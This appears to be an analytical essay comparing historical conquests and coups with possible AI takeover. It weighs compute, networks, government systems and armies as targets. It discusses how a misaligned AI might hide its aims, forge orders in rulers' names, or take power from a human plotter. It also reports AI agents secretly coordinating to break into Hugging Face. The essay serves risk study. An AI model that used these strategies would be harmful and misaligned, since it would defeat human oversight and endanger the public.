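# Seizing the capital and pacifying the country: what the two phases of conquest would mean in an AI takeover

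## The two phases of conquest and how they entered the debate on AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power. None has happened, so people who want to judge how one might go reason partly from history, and they often look to conquests of large societies by very small forces. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares a future AI to the Spanish and Portuguese commanders who overran the Aztec and Inca empires and the main ports of the Indian Ocean within a few decades. Such comparisons tend to focus on the quick first phase of a conquest, when a few hundred men enter a city and an empire loses its ruler. Many conquests also had a second, much slower phase, in which the victors tried to make the people they now claimed to rule obey them.

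Capital seizure, the quick phase, is the capture of whatever lets the holder command a society or stops its former rulers from commanding it. The "capital" is defined by what its capture achieves, so it need not be a city. For most of history it was one, because the ruler, the treasury and the garrison were in the same place, but a captive emperor can serve the same purpose if his subjects still follow his orders. An army can also stop the old rulers from commanding without gaining command itself. If it burns the palace and scatters the court, it may have nobody to give orders through.

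Pacification is the work, after a seizure, of making a population obey or making its resistance harmless. Villagers who pay their taxes have been pacified, and so have people who fled to the mountains, pay nothing and can hurt nobody. The term is the conquerors' euphemism for a process that involved a good deal of killing. In July 1573, Philip II of Spain issued ordinances for the "pacification" of the Indies. In the English text of *The Laws of the Indies*, his officials are to discover a territory, pacify it, subject it "to our obedience", and then look for a site where Spaniards can settle. Spain had held the Aztec capital for half a century by then, but Philip was still legislating for provinces that nobody had yet pacified.

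### Three capitals and what came after

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and on 13 August 1521, after a siege of about eleven weeks, the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered at Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *The End of the Affair* (2021) that the war of 1519–21 began the Conquest, whereas popular histories often end it with the surrender. He means partly the long quarrel over how to justify and remember the Conquest, but the military record also supports the claim. According to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), about a thousand Spaniards were present at the end of the siege, they were very far from controlling Mexico, and two native city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were poised to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years, with native allies supplying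 most of the fighters. In the Mixtón War of 1540–42, the Caxcan people tried to push the Spaniards out of northwestern Mexico, and Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's commanders at Tenochtitlan, died in the campaign against them.

In Peru, nearly four decades separated the two phases. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532, gave orders through him for months, had him killed in July 1533 and entered the capital, Cuzco, that November. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco escaped, raised an army and besieged them in Cuzco. According to Kokotajlo, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but they still could not retake the city. Kokotajlo is not a historian and worked from encyclopedia articles. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the northwest, where he and later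 his sons kept up an independent Inca court while the Spaniards fought a civil war. A Spanish expedition finally took Vilcabamba in 1572 and captured the last of those sons, Túpac Amaru. The viceroy had him beheaded in Cuzco.

The American-led invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003. By 9 April, American troops held the centre of Baghdad and Saddam Hussein's government had stopped functioning. On 1 May, President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations. About 140 American service members had died by then, and more than 4,000 others died before the last troops left in December 2011. More than a hundred thousand Iraqis died, most of them after Baghdad fell. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, the largest body in the country that might have carried out its orders, and put several hundred thousand trained men out of work. Insurgents blew up the United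 Nations headquarters in Baghdad that August. The revolt continued after American forces captured Saddam in December, and in 2004 they fought two battles for the city of Fallujah. For years after Saddam's government fell, Iraq's new rulers could barely command the country.

In all these cases the gap between seizing the capital and pacifying the country was wide, but in others it nearly disappeared. Japan's government surrendered in 1945 with its administration intact, the emperor told his subjects to accept the surrender, and the occupiers met almost no armed resistance. So a second phase is common after a seizure but not certain, and its length depends on what the conqueror has captured.

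### What would count as an AI takeover

The usual worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose aims conflict with what its developers intended. Misalignment alone does not amount to takeover, since a misaligned system may be too weak to act on its aims, or its developers may notice and retrain it. The definition of takeover also excludes cases where AI systems gain power by making and keeping a bargain with humans, however lopsided the terms. It includes cases where they make the bargain intending to break it later.

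"Effectively all power" is a demanding standard. Cortés, for example, held the Aztec capital in August 1521 but did not hold effectively all power in Mexico. Seizing a capital amounts to a takeover only if whatever remains outside it cannot undo the seizure.

A fast takeover is one whose decisive steps take days to months and leave little time for an organised response. Baghdad fell fast by this definition, but Tenochtitlan did not, since more than two years passed between the landing and the surrender. Peru depends on which step counts as decisive, because the ambush of Atahualpa took an afternoon and the march into Cuzco came a year later. The speed of a takeover also differs from the speed at which AI improves, though stories about the future often combine the two. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, covers Kokotajlo's later forecast, in which a race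 between the United States and China speeds up an already rapid path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could end in takeover by misaligned AI. Rapid progress makes a quick seizure easier to imagine, but it doesn't determine how long the seizure would take or what would follow it.

In a gradual takeover, control passes to AI systems over years, with or without an open revolt. Companies, ministries and armies might hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, and eventually find that they could not regain control of them. It would be hard to date the equivalent of the capital's fall in such a takeover.

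### The conquistadors as precedents

Kokotajlo's February 2020 essay argued against a simple model of how an AI takeover would have to work. He described the model in a short talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, and said that many people he spoke to held it. In this model, an AI would first appear in a laboratory with little money and few resources. To win, it would need more strength than the rest of the world combined, and starting from so little, it could get there only with god-like intelligence or technology. In one version, which he has called the China Argument, China is far more capable than any individual person and cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any person before it could.

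Kokotajlo's counterexamples were the conquistadors. Cortés set out with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons against an empire of several million people. Pizarro attacked a larger empire with fewer men. In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, helped plan the capture of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He had largely carried out the plan by 1513, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo lists four handicaps these men shared. They had a tiny fraction of the resources in play, their technology and cunning were only somewhat better than their opponents', they knew very little about the places they were invading, and they spent much of the time fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

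Kokotajlo argues that one adventurer's success could be luck, but that three from the same corner of Europe within thirty years need an explanation. He thinks technology is only part of it, and offers a thought experiment in which Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and goes home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He thinks they would have lacked practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for over a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. They knew which outrages people would tolerate and when they could safely break their word, while the rulers they met had never dealt with anything similar. The argument depends on his guess about how the experiment would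 turn out, and someone who thinks steel and horses decided the conquests will guess differently. When a listener at the talk suggested that Spanish armour had made its wearers close to invulnerable, Kokotajlo answered that many of the Spaniards had swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that they came close to annihilation several times.

He concludes that an AI would not need swarms of self-replicating machines to take over. Better software for drones and missile defence, better intelligence analysis and better propaganda might be enough if the AI were about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was to his. He acknowledges that three case studies prove nothing about AI, but a more modest point still holds. If small forces have sometimes beaten large societies without being more powerful overall, then "it would have to be stronger than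 everyone else combined" is a bad reason for dismissing the danger.

Readers objected almost at once that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Matthew Barnett, one of the two people the essay credits, argued that Old World diseases had wrecked both American empires, and that a society that has lost most of its people and its chain of command can fall to nearly anyone. In Peru, smallpox had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa had just won the war of succession that followed. On this view, we can learn something about pandemics from the conquests, but very little about cunning. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded and added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." Later, after reading what he calls three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and said that his original claims had been correct.

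He had two main arguments. The first was that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The second was that even if an epidemic had cut the strength of the American empires by nine tenths, the Spaniards would still have faced odds of about a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. The second argument assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population, but Barnett held that a society that loses nine tenths of its people loses the ability to act together at all. The reply to Barnett is fairly good for Mexico, since Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won his own most important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, but it is weaker for Peru. Afonso's case helps less than it seems to, because he wanted only ports and never tried to rule the hinterland, so he could leave most of the population alone.

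### Where the story stops

In the June talk, Kokotajlo replaced the arithmetic with his own model. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." The conqueror offers a better Schelling point (an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too) than the other claimants to the throne, and defeats them in battle one at a time. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight, so the force's starting size is a poor guide to its final size. This model fits Cortés and Pizarro well. It is harder to apply to AI, because an AI might not need anyone to obey it. Kokotajlo also said in the talk that an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military.

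Kokotajlo's essay measures success by an earlier event. He calls the conquistadors successful in the sense that they achieved their goals, and writes that two years after invading, Cortés "ruled the place", which overstates Spanish control of Mexico in 1521. He covers the following decades in one sentence, which says that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and asserted hegemony over the region. He says more about Peru, mentioning Manco's revolt and the date 1572, but he doesn't use this later history in his lessons, which concern how a small force can conquer quickly. He comes closest to describing a second phase for AI in a brief scenario where a human faction with AI advisers wins a war and the advisers end up in charge, relying on obedient people to crush everyone else's revolts.

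He explained why he stopped early when a reader pressed him on how little of the Americas the Spaniards controlled at first. He replied that what matters is the window of opportunity for resistance. In his view, if people have no realistic chance of driving the invader out after a certain date, they are conquered from that date, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This is the right thing for someone worried about AI to ask about, but the fall of a capital is a poor way to date the closing of the window. Three years after the Spaniards entered Cuzco, Manco had them under siege there. Even if the window had closed by then, nobody inside the walls could have known it.

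Applying the comparison to AI therefore means asking what the capital would be in a society that runs on data centres, networks, governments and weapons, and whether controlling any one of these would bring control of the rest. It also means asking what pacification would involve and why an AI would want it. The conquistadors needed a second phase because they needed tribute and labour. An AI with other needs might skip it, or might find that it depended on people for longer than it expected. The phases could also happen in reverse order, if a society came to rely on AI systems so heavily that it was in effect pacified while humans still nominally held the capital.

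## What taking a capital achieves

Taking a capital can break the defenders' command, show everyone who has won, and give the conqueror the means of rule. Command breaks because the people who gave the orders are dead, captive or out of touch with those who carried them out. The means of rule include the treasury, the arsenal, the records and the officials who know how to use them. A conqueror can get some of these things without the rest. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months before he entered Cuzco. The Americans took Baghdad and broke Saddam's command in three weeks, then gave up a large part of the means of rule when they dissolved his army.

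All three effects depend on the opponent being centralised. If every unit waits for orders from one headquarters, capturing it stops them all, but commanders who usually decide for themselves will go on fighting. News that the capital has fallen settles who has won only if people already treat whoever holds it as the ruler. A conqueror finds a full treasury only if the state has gathered its revenue in one place. The British army gained very little in any of these ways when it took Philadelphia in September 1777. The American Congress moved from the city to a smaller town, the thirteen states kept their own governments and militias, and the British left the following June.

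In *Coup d'État* (2016, first published in 1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak describes a seizure of power that centralisation made possible. The United States had pressed South Korea to merge the security organisations of its army, navy and air force so that they would respond better to North Korean raids. Two years after the merged command opened, an assassin killed President Park Chung Hee, and the two-star general who led the command, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to arrest the army's chief of staff and make himself president. Luttwak thinks Chun would have failed if there had still been three competing organisations. Rulers who fear coups often keep rival forces and discourage them from talking to one another, a practice Luttwak blames for several Arab defeats in war. He expects a plotter to have more trouble in a decentralised state. In 2022 he told the interviewer Jon Baskin that if someone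 seized the Oval Office and began phoning out orders, people would ignore the calls unless the caller had recognisably won an election. The governors of the fifty states, with their own National Guard units, would be a further obstacle.

### Coups as coordination games

Military coups show the second effect most clearly, because the plotters usually control only a small part of the army and the rest of the officers have to decide how to respond. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that these officers are playing a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about them. He rejects the older views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or that it resembles an election, won by the side with more support among the officers. Most of the officers he interviewed said that their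 own politics had little to do with which side they joined.

Officers had two reasons to care what everyone else would do: backing the losers is dangerous, and a coup that splits the army evenly can become a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh points to Spain, where an unresolved coup in 1936 led to three years of war, and says that officers sometimes back a side they dislike because it seems to be winning. Plotters therefore try to make victory look settled before it is, because the army will join them if enough officers believe it already has. *Seizing Power* (Sutton, 2016), a review of Singh's book, gives his term for this tactic, "making a fact".

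Suppose a country has ten garrisons, and each will join a coup once it believes enough others have joined. The numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Without an announcement, only the first garrison joins, because each of the rest is waiting for at least two others. Now suppose the plotters announce on the radio that five garrisons have joined, and all ten believe it. The six that require five or fewer join at once. The seventh then has the six it needs, the eighth has its seven, and so on until all ten have joined. The announcement was false when the plotters made it, but once the first six had joined, each had five others with it, so none had reason to go back.

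A smaller lie would have been enough. If the garrisons had believed that two had joined, three would have moved, and the other seven would have followed one at a time. And if one of the garrisons that required two had required only one, the coup would have spread through the whole army without any announcement. An outsider could hardly have seen that difference beforehand, which helps explain why coups are so hard to predict. But if the president appears on another channel before anyone has moved, and the garrisons conclude that only one has really joined, the other nine stay in barracks.

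It matters that the garrisons hear the claim together, because a commander who suspects that the plotters are lying still has to consider whether the others believe them. The commander who requires five other garrisons will join if he expects the five less cautious ones to act on the broadcast, even if he doubts it himself. A private message gives him no such reason, since he can't tell who else received it. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* quotes Singh making this point about Venezuela in 2019, when the opposition leader Juan Guaidó went online to call for an uprising. An officer who saw Guaidó's post would not have known how many other officers had seen it.

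Plotters' announcements may mislead even officers who know that plotters lie and discount what they say. The economist Chris Edmond (2007) shows why with a formal model in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*. In it, a regime has a hidden strength θ and falls if the share of citizens who rebel is larger than θ. Each citizen who rebels loses p whatever happens and gains 1 if the regime falls. Citizens see only noisy private signals of θ. If the regime cannot tamper with these signals, it falls whenever θ is below 1 − p, so if p is 0.4, every regime weaker than 0.6 falls.

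Edmond then lets the regime spend resources to secretly raise everyone's signal. The citizens know that it can do this, but regimes of different strengths raise the signal by different amounts, so nobody knows exactly how much to discount. Each citizen also thinks that the others have seen inflated signals and may stay at home. When the signals are precise enough, the threshold drops below 1 − p, and some regimes survive that would otherwise have fallen. Edmond models a government facing a crowd, so the result applies to plotters only by analogy, but it suggests that they don't need gullible officers.

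### The evidence for Singh's theory

Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) reports that, by Singh's count, almost 70 per cent of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40 per cent of those led by majors and colonels and under 30 per cent of those led by lower ranks. Singh attributes this to a general's greater ability to persuade people that the army is behind him. He also found that coups succeed more often in countries where earlier ones succeeded, which he attributes to officers' expectations.

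Both findings have other explanations. Sutton notes that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons, which would fit the view of a coup as a battle. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds that officers could easily blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and still follow a respected new leader. The figures also cover only the quick phase of taking power. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes a definition under which a coup succeeds if it displaces the government for at least one week, so a junta that lost the country after eight days would count as a success.

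The argument rests more on the case studies. According to a review in Good Authority, Singh used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. An earlier Ghanaian coup, in 1966, resembles the garrison example. Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events* gives the account of Kwame Nkrumah, the president overthrown in that coup. In his account, eight of the 124 soldiers sent to take the radio station got through. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka announced from there at six in the morning that the army and police had taken over, while resistance by the presidential guard was still growing. Nkrumah had good reason to stress how hard his guards fought, but he still lost power.

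In April 1967 a group of junior officers tried the same thing against the new government. EAUMF's *April 17, 1967* recounts that Lieutenant S. B. Arthur announced on Radio Ghana that he had taken over the country, and his fellow plotters killed Kotoka, but the attempt failed. Singh argues that it came close because the broadcast created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. Rabinowitz replies that loyal mid-level officers simply arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. Arthur's rank offers a partial defence of Singh's argument, since few officers would have expected the army to follow a lieutenant, but loyalty still seems to have contributed to the coup's failure.

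The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence against treating a coup as a battle, because the side with more force lost. The plotters, who detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had the support of the top military commanders. Their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, had far less force. In Singh's account, summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side won by convincing the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled their attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and soon gave up.

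### Turkey in 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters blocked the Bosphorus bridges and captured most of the top commanders. At 11.30 p.m. they took the studios of the state broadcaster, TRT, and forced a newsreader to announce that the military had taken over the administration of the state. By morning they were surrendering. Orbach and Rabinowitz consider this a serious problem for Singh, since the plotters had seized broadcasters and declared victory, much as he would have advised.

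The order of events supports Singh's argument. Soon after midnight, a presenter at CNN Türk, a private channel, telephoned Erdoğan, who had been on holiday at a coastal resort, and held her phone up to the camera as he urged people to take to the streets. In a poll that Hale cites, 84 per cent of respondents said they had watched. According to *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017), the plotters raided CNN Türk only after he had spoken. They also failed to capture the main telecommunications company and the station controlling the television satellite. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh criticises them for leaving other channels on air and for having a newsreader read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face makes people think that he expects to win. The plotters seem to have understood this, because they pressed the chief of the general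 staff, whom they had taken captive, to read their statement on television. He refused.

The crowds are harder for Singh to explain. According to Orbach, Singh thinks street protest is unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. In Turkey, thousands of people blocked tanks, mosque loudspeakers across the country called for resistance, and one district office of the governing party in Ankara contacted 105,000 members within half an hour. Esen and Gumuscu argue that the crowds may have persuaded undecided officers to stay out. If so, the coup was still a coordination game, but officers' expectations depended on civilians and several channels of communication. Singh's defence also risks making his theory impossible to disprove, because no failed coup could count against it if every failure shows that the plotters managed their message badly.

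Luttwak had already written in the 2016 preface to his handbook that plotters cannot expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters and social media has made broadcasting less important. In a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Stage a Coup*, he says the mechanics of coups have not changed, because plotters can shut down the media and switch off the internet at the sites that house its equipment. Both remarks can be true if holding one station is now nearly useless and silencing all the others matters more than it used to. The Turkish plotters would also have needed to silence phones and mosques.

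### A claimant people can imagine obeying

The first difficulty for an AI is that this mechanism requires a claimant for the ten garrisons to join. Officers must believe that other officers will obey him, whether or not they like him. Orbach gives two cases in which that belief depended on a single man. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, few could imagine the army turning against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers held much of the city centre and some generals were inclined to support them, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down.

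An AI that announced it had taken power would have a worse problem than the anonymous Turkish council. A commander would have to believe that his colleagues were about to take orders from a machine, and that they expected him to do the same. Few commanders would believe that today, though more might if armies became used to acting on instructions from AI systems. Without that belief, an AI could break a government's command without setting off a cascade, and would then have to defeat or disable the nine remaining garrisons itself. Kokotajlo's picture of takeover as diplomacy also depends on people being willing to obey an AI. An AI could avoid this problem by using a human figurehead, and people who used AI to stage their own coup would not face it.

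An AI could also give orders in the name of the existing rulers. Plotters make announcements because they need people to transfer their obedience from one ruler to another. An AI wouldn't need that transfer if officials already obeyed the president and mistook its orders for the president's. King Hassan II of Morocco did something similar on a small scale in 1972, when rebel pilots attacked his airliner. According to the obituary that Statecraft quotes, he took the radio himself and shouted that the tyrant was dead, fooling the pilots into breaking off the attack.

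A deception of this kind could fail quickly. Officials might question an order that the president would never give, and the real president could appear on television, as Erdoğan did. An AI would have to control what the rulers learned as well as what they seemed to say, or else keep its orders close to those they would have given anyway. But while the deception lasted, the AI could secretly use the treasury, the arsenal and the officials. A seizure that nobody noticed would also give opponents no warning and no moment at which to act together. Erdoğan, by contrast, first heard of the coup from a relative who had seen troops on the bridge, and Turks went out to resist because they could see what was happening and knew that others could see it too.

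## Compute, communications, government and weapons as the capital

In a modern state, at least four things could serve as the capital for an AI to seize: the data centres that run AI systems, the networks that carry orders, the offices and software through which a government makes decisions, and the armed forces. They differ in whether losing them would stop the defenders from commanding or mostly cost them money, and in whether whoever held them could use them to make people obey or only to keep the defenders out. It also matters whether seizing one would help the AI seize the next, and whether the defenders could cut off or do without what they had lost.

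### Compute

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, has few owners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google has the largest share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

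The data centers are more scattered than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built and the AI developer Anthropic uses, first in November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, rather more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so New Carlisle may not be the largest.

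By a rough calculation, the largest data centre, New Carlisle, holds only a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts at that date. If everyone else's chips used power about as efficiently, the world total was between 13 and 19 gigawatts. New Carlisle's present capacity would be 5 to 8 per cent of that, and a smaller part of today's total. A conqueror who planned to seize the largest data centre would also have to keep revising the target, because several sites have held that position in turn and, by Epoch AI's count, the record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. New Carlisle may not hold the lead for long.

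Owning compute also differs from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware their models run on and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. SpaceXAI owns the original Colossus site, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. An AI that had taken over all of OpenAI's software would therefore still run mostly on rented machines, which their owners could turn off.

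A government that lost its AI data centres could still command, at least for now, because a president can telephone a general without AI chips. Nor would anyone obey an AI merely because it held the chips. Compute is worth taking because the AI can use it to run more copies of itself, which can do more research, planning and hacking. But the defenders can cut off compute more easily than any other candidate for the capital, since a large data centre is at a known address and stops working without power. The AI also can't destroy all the compute to deny it to others, as an army might burn a palace, because it needs somewhere to run. Compute resembles Cortés's base on the coast more than it resembles Tenochtitlan, because he needed the base to be in Mexico but holding it gave him no authority over the Aztecs.

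### Communications networks

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also matter in communications, because they sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, the rented storage and processing on which many websites, banks and public services run. In 2022 the American Defense Department divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among those three and Oracle. Undersea cables are less concentrated. Several hundred of them carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans, and most large countries are connected to many, so traffic can usually take another route if one fails.

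Small countries may have only one international cable. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's, and most Tongans had little or no internet connection to the outside world for about five weeks, but their government kept governing. Shared software can fail more widely than any cable. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but no government fell, and CrowdStrike gained no control over anybody.

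Losing the networks would still interfere with command more directly than losing compute, because orders have to reach the people who carry them out. Armed forces prepare for this. Every new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and nobody can reach them. Few ministries have anything similar, and a civil administration without phones or email would soon be relying on guesses. It would probably keep working, though, with local officials making more of the decisions.

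An AI that controlled the communications networks could use them to silence the defenders or to give orders in their name, but each use would interfere with the other. Shutting the networks down would alert everyone and block the AI's forged orders, while leaving them running would let the real president contradict those orders. The networks would be most useful to the AI as a way to reach the other candidates for the capital, because ministries, data centres and some weapons all connect to them. However, the AI's own copies would also need the networks to work together, and the defenders might decide to shut the networks down.

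### Government decision systems

A government's decision systems are the offices, records and software it uses to decide who pays which tax, who gets a pension and whom the police arrest. Of the four candidates for the capital, these systems come closest to supplying obedience, because people comply with most official decisions out of habit, without asking who made them. A driver who gets a fine in the usual envelope will normally pay it. An AI that controlled the system that issues fines would not have to persuade the driver, and it would also have the state's money and records.

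But the habit covers only routine decisions. If a tax office demanded everyone's savings by Friday, judges, journalists and its own staff would quickly challenge it. The systems are also spread across thousands of separate offices, many with old software that connects to nothing else, and an intruder in the pensions department has no power over the police. Losing one system would hurt the defenders slowly, because a state that can't collect taxes still functions the next morning and may have found another way to collect them by the end of the year.

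A ranking like Epoch AI's would be hard to make for governments, because outsiders can photograph a data centre from orbit but can't see how far a ministry relies on software. The list of suppliers gives a partial idea. In July 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Having only four suppliers is still better than having one, because if every ministry and military headquarters ran on the same company's model, they would all share any hidden flaw in it, and someone who controlled the company's updates would have a way into each. South Korea's merged security command gave Chun Doo Hwan a similar opening.

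### Armed force

Armed force differs from the other candidates for the capital because the people who hold it can take the others back. Soldiers can walk into a data centre and switch it off, or guard a ministry while officials restore its records. A government that has lost its army may keep issuing orders, but it can do little to enforce them.

The world's armed forces are divided among nearly all its states. Nine states have nuclear weapons, though the United States and Russia hold the great majority of the warheads. Control within each state is usually much more centralised, with one person at the top. That person's authority would be hard for an AI to steal, because it depends on officers and soldiers accepting each order. An AI that obtained a general's passwords could use his email, but the several thousand people in his brigade could still refuse the orders it sent.

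*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes how automation could change this. The report is about people who use AI to seize a country. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, though no system did when the report came out. It identifies three factors that would make coups more likely.

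- *Singular loyalty.* Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. A head of state might insist on this during a crisis, on the ground that he is already commander-in-chief.
- *Secret loyalty.* AI systems could appear to serve an institution while serving someone else. The chief executive of an AI company, having replaced his engineers with obedient systems, could order those systems to plant a hidden loyalty in the next generation, which would plant it in the one after, until some descendant was running the army's drones.
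- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. Forethought thinks a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if the AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, so whoever had sole use of them could put more labour into strategy and weapons research than the whole world does now.

The report's central argument concerns soldiers, because anyone who stages a coup today needs some of them to cooperate. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in established democracies to soldiers who are loyal to their institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. In the example of the ten garrisons, a garrison of autonomous weapons that obeyed the plotter would join first, whatever the other nine did, and would carry out illegal orders unless somebody had built the weapons to refuse them. Forethought adds that a plotter wouldn't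 need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

That last point is weaker than it seems. If Singh is right about coups, a few battalions were enough because officers elsewhere expected the army to accept the new ruler. Robots can replace the battalions that take the palace, but they don't create that expectation. A popular president with a robot brigade might still benefit from it, but a plotter whom no officer could imagine obeying would have to fight the army and would need enough robots to defeat it.

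Forethought describes four ways a plotter could gain control of military machines. He could command forces designed to obey him, use forces that are secretly loyal to him, hack existing forces, or build new ones in secret. The first three require the army to have already deployed autonomous weapons, and Forethought judged in April 2025 that existing systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them.

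### From human plotters to an AI acting for itself

Of the three factors, secret loyalty carries over best to an AI that no human is directing. A human plotter has to plant the loyalty without anyone noticing, whereas a misaligned AI might acquire its hidden aims by accident in training and would only need to conceal them. Passing those aims on to a successor would be harder, because the AI would have to solve the problem its own developers failed to solve, which is making an AI share its designer's aims. A successor with somewhat different aims could treat the older AI as an obstacle.

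A robot army with singular loyalty to the president would still be vulnerable to an AI, because it would carry out any order it identified as his. It would not obey an AI directly, but an AI that could imitate him convincingly, or that drafted the orders he approved, would gain control of it, and no human officers would be left to question why he was behaving oddly.

A chief executive can demand exclusive access to the strongest system and allot himself the compute to run it. An AI would already be the strongest system, but it would have to obtain the compute by theft or by doing useful work, while watched by people who might shut it down. The human plotter has a clear advantage here, and he can also appear on television after taking power.

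An AI might therefore do better to let a human seize power first. Forethought briefly describes a case in which someone stages a successful coup with AI systems that only seem to be on his side, and they then take power from him. He would already have supplied the legitimacy and removed the courts and rival commanders, so the systems would need to displace only him and his circle. This depends on him not noticing in time that the systems aren't on his side, and Forethought expects that few people would attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI.

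The report's main illustration, about the director of a government AI project, ends when combat robots surround the White House and he declares himself head of state while the generals watch helplessly. It doesn't cover what the fifty governors or other nuclear powers do next. Forethought argues separately that a new ruler could reduce the impact of strikes and disobedience by replacing people with AI workers, but the scenario ends at about the same point as Kokotajlo's account of Mexico.

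### Access, disruption, control and possession

Reports of AI "taking over" a computer system can mean several things. An intruder has access if it can read or use something the owners meant to keep closed. It causes disruption if the owners can no longer use the system themselves. It has control if it can make the system do what it wants, and lasting possession if it keeps control after the owners notice and try to take it back. The Spaniards controlled Cuzco from 1533, but only Manco's siege three years later tested whether they had lasting possession. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a similar test, in which humans have lost control when the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does.

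Two intrusions in 2026 can be used to test the distinction. In July, agents run by OpenAI, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of them a difficult hacking test, with reduced safeguards, and had meant to keep them offline and isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI.

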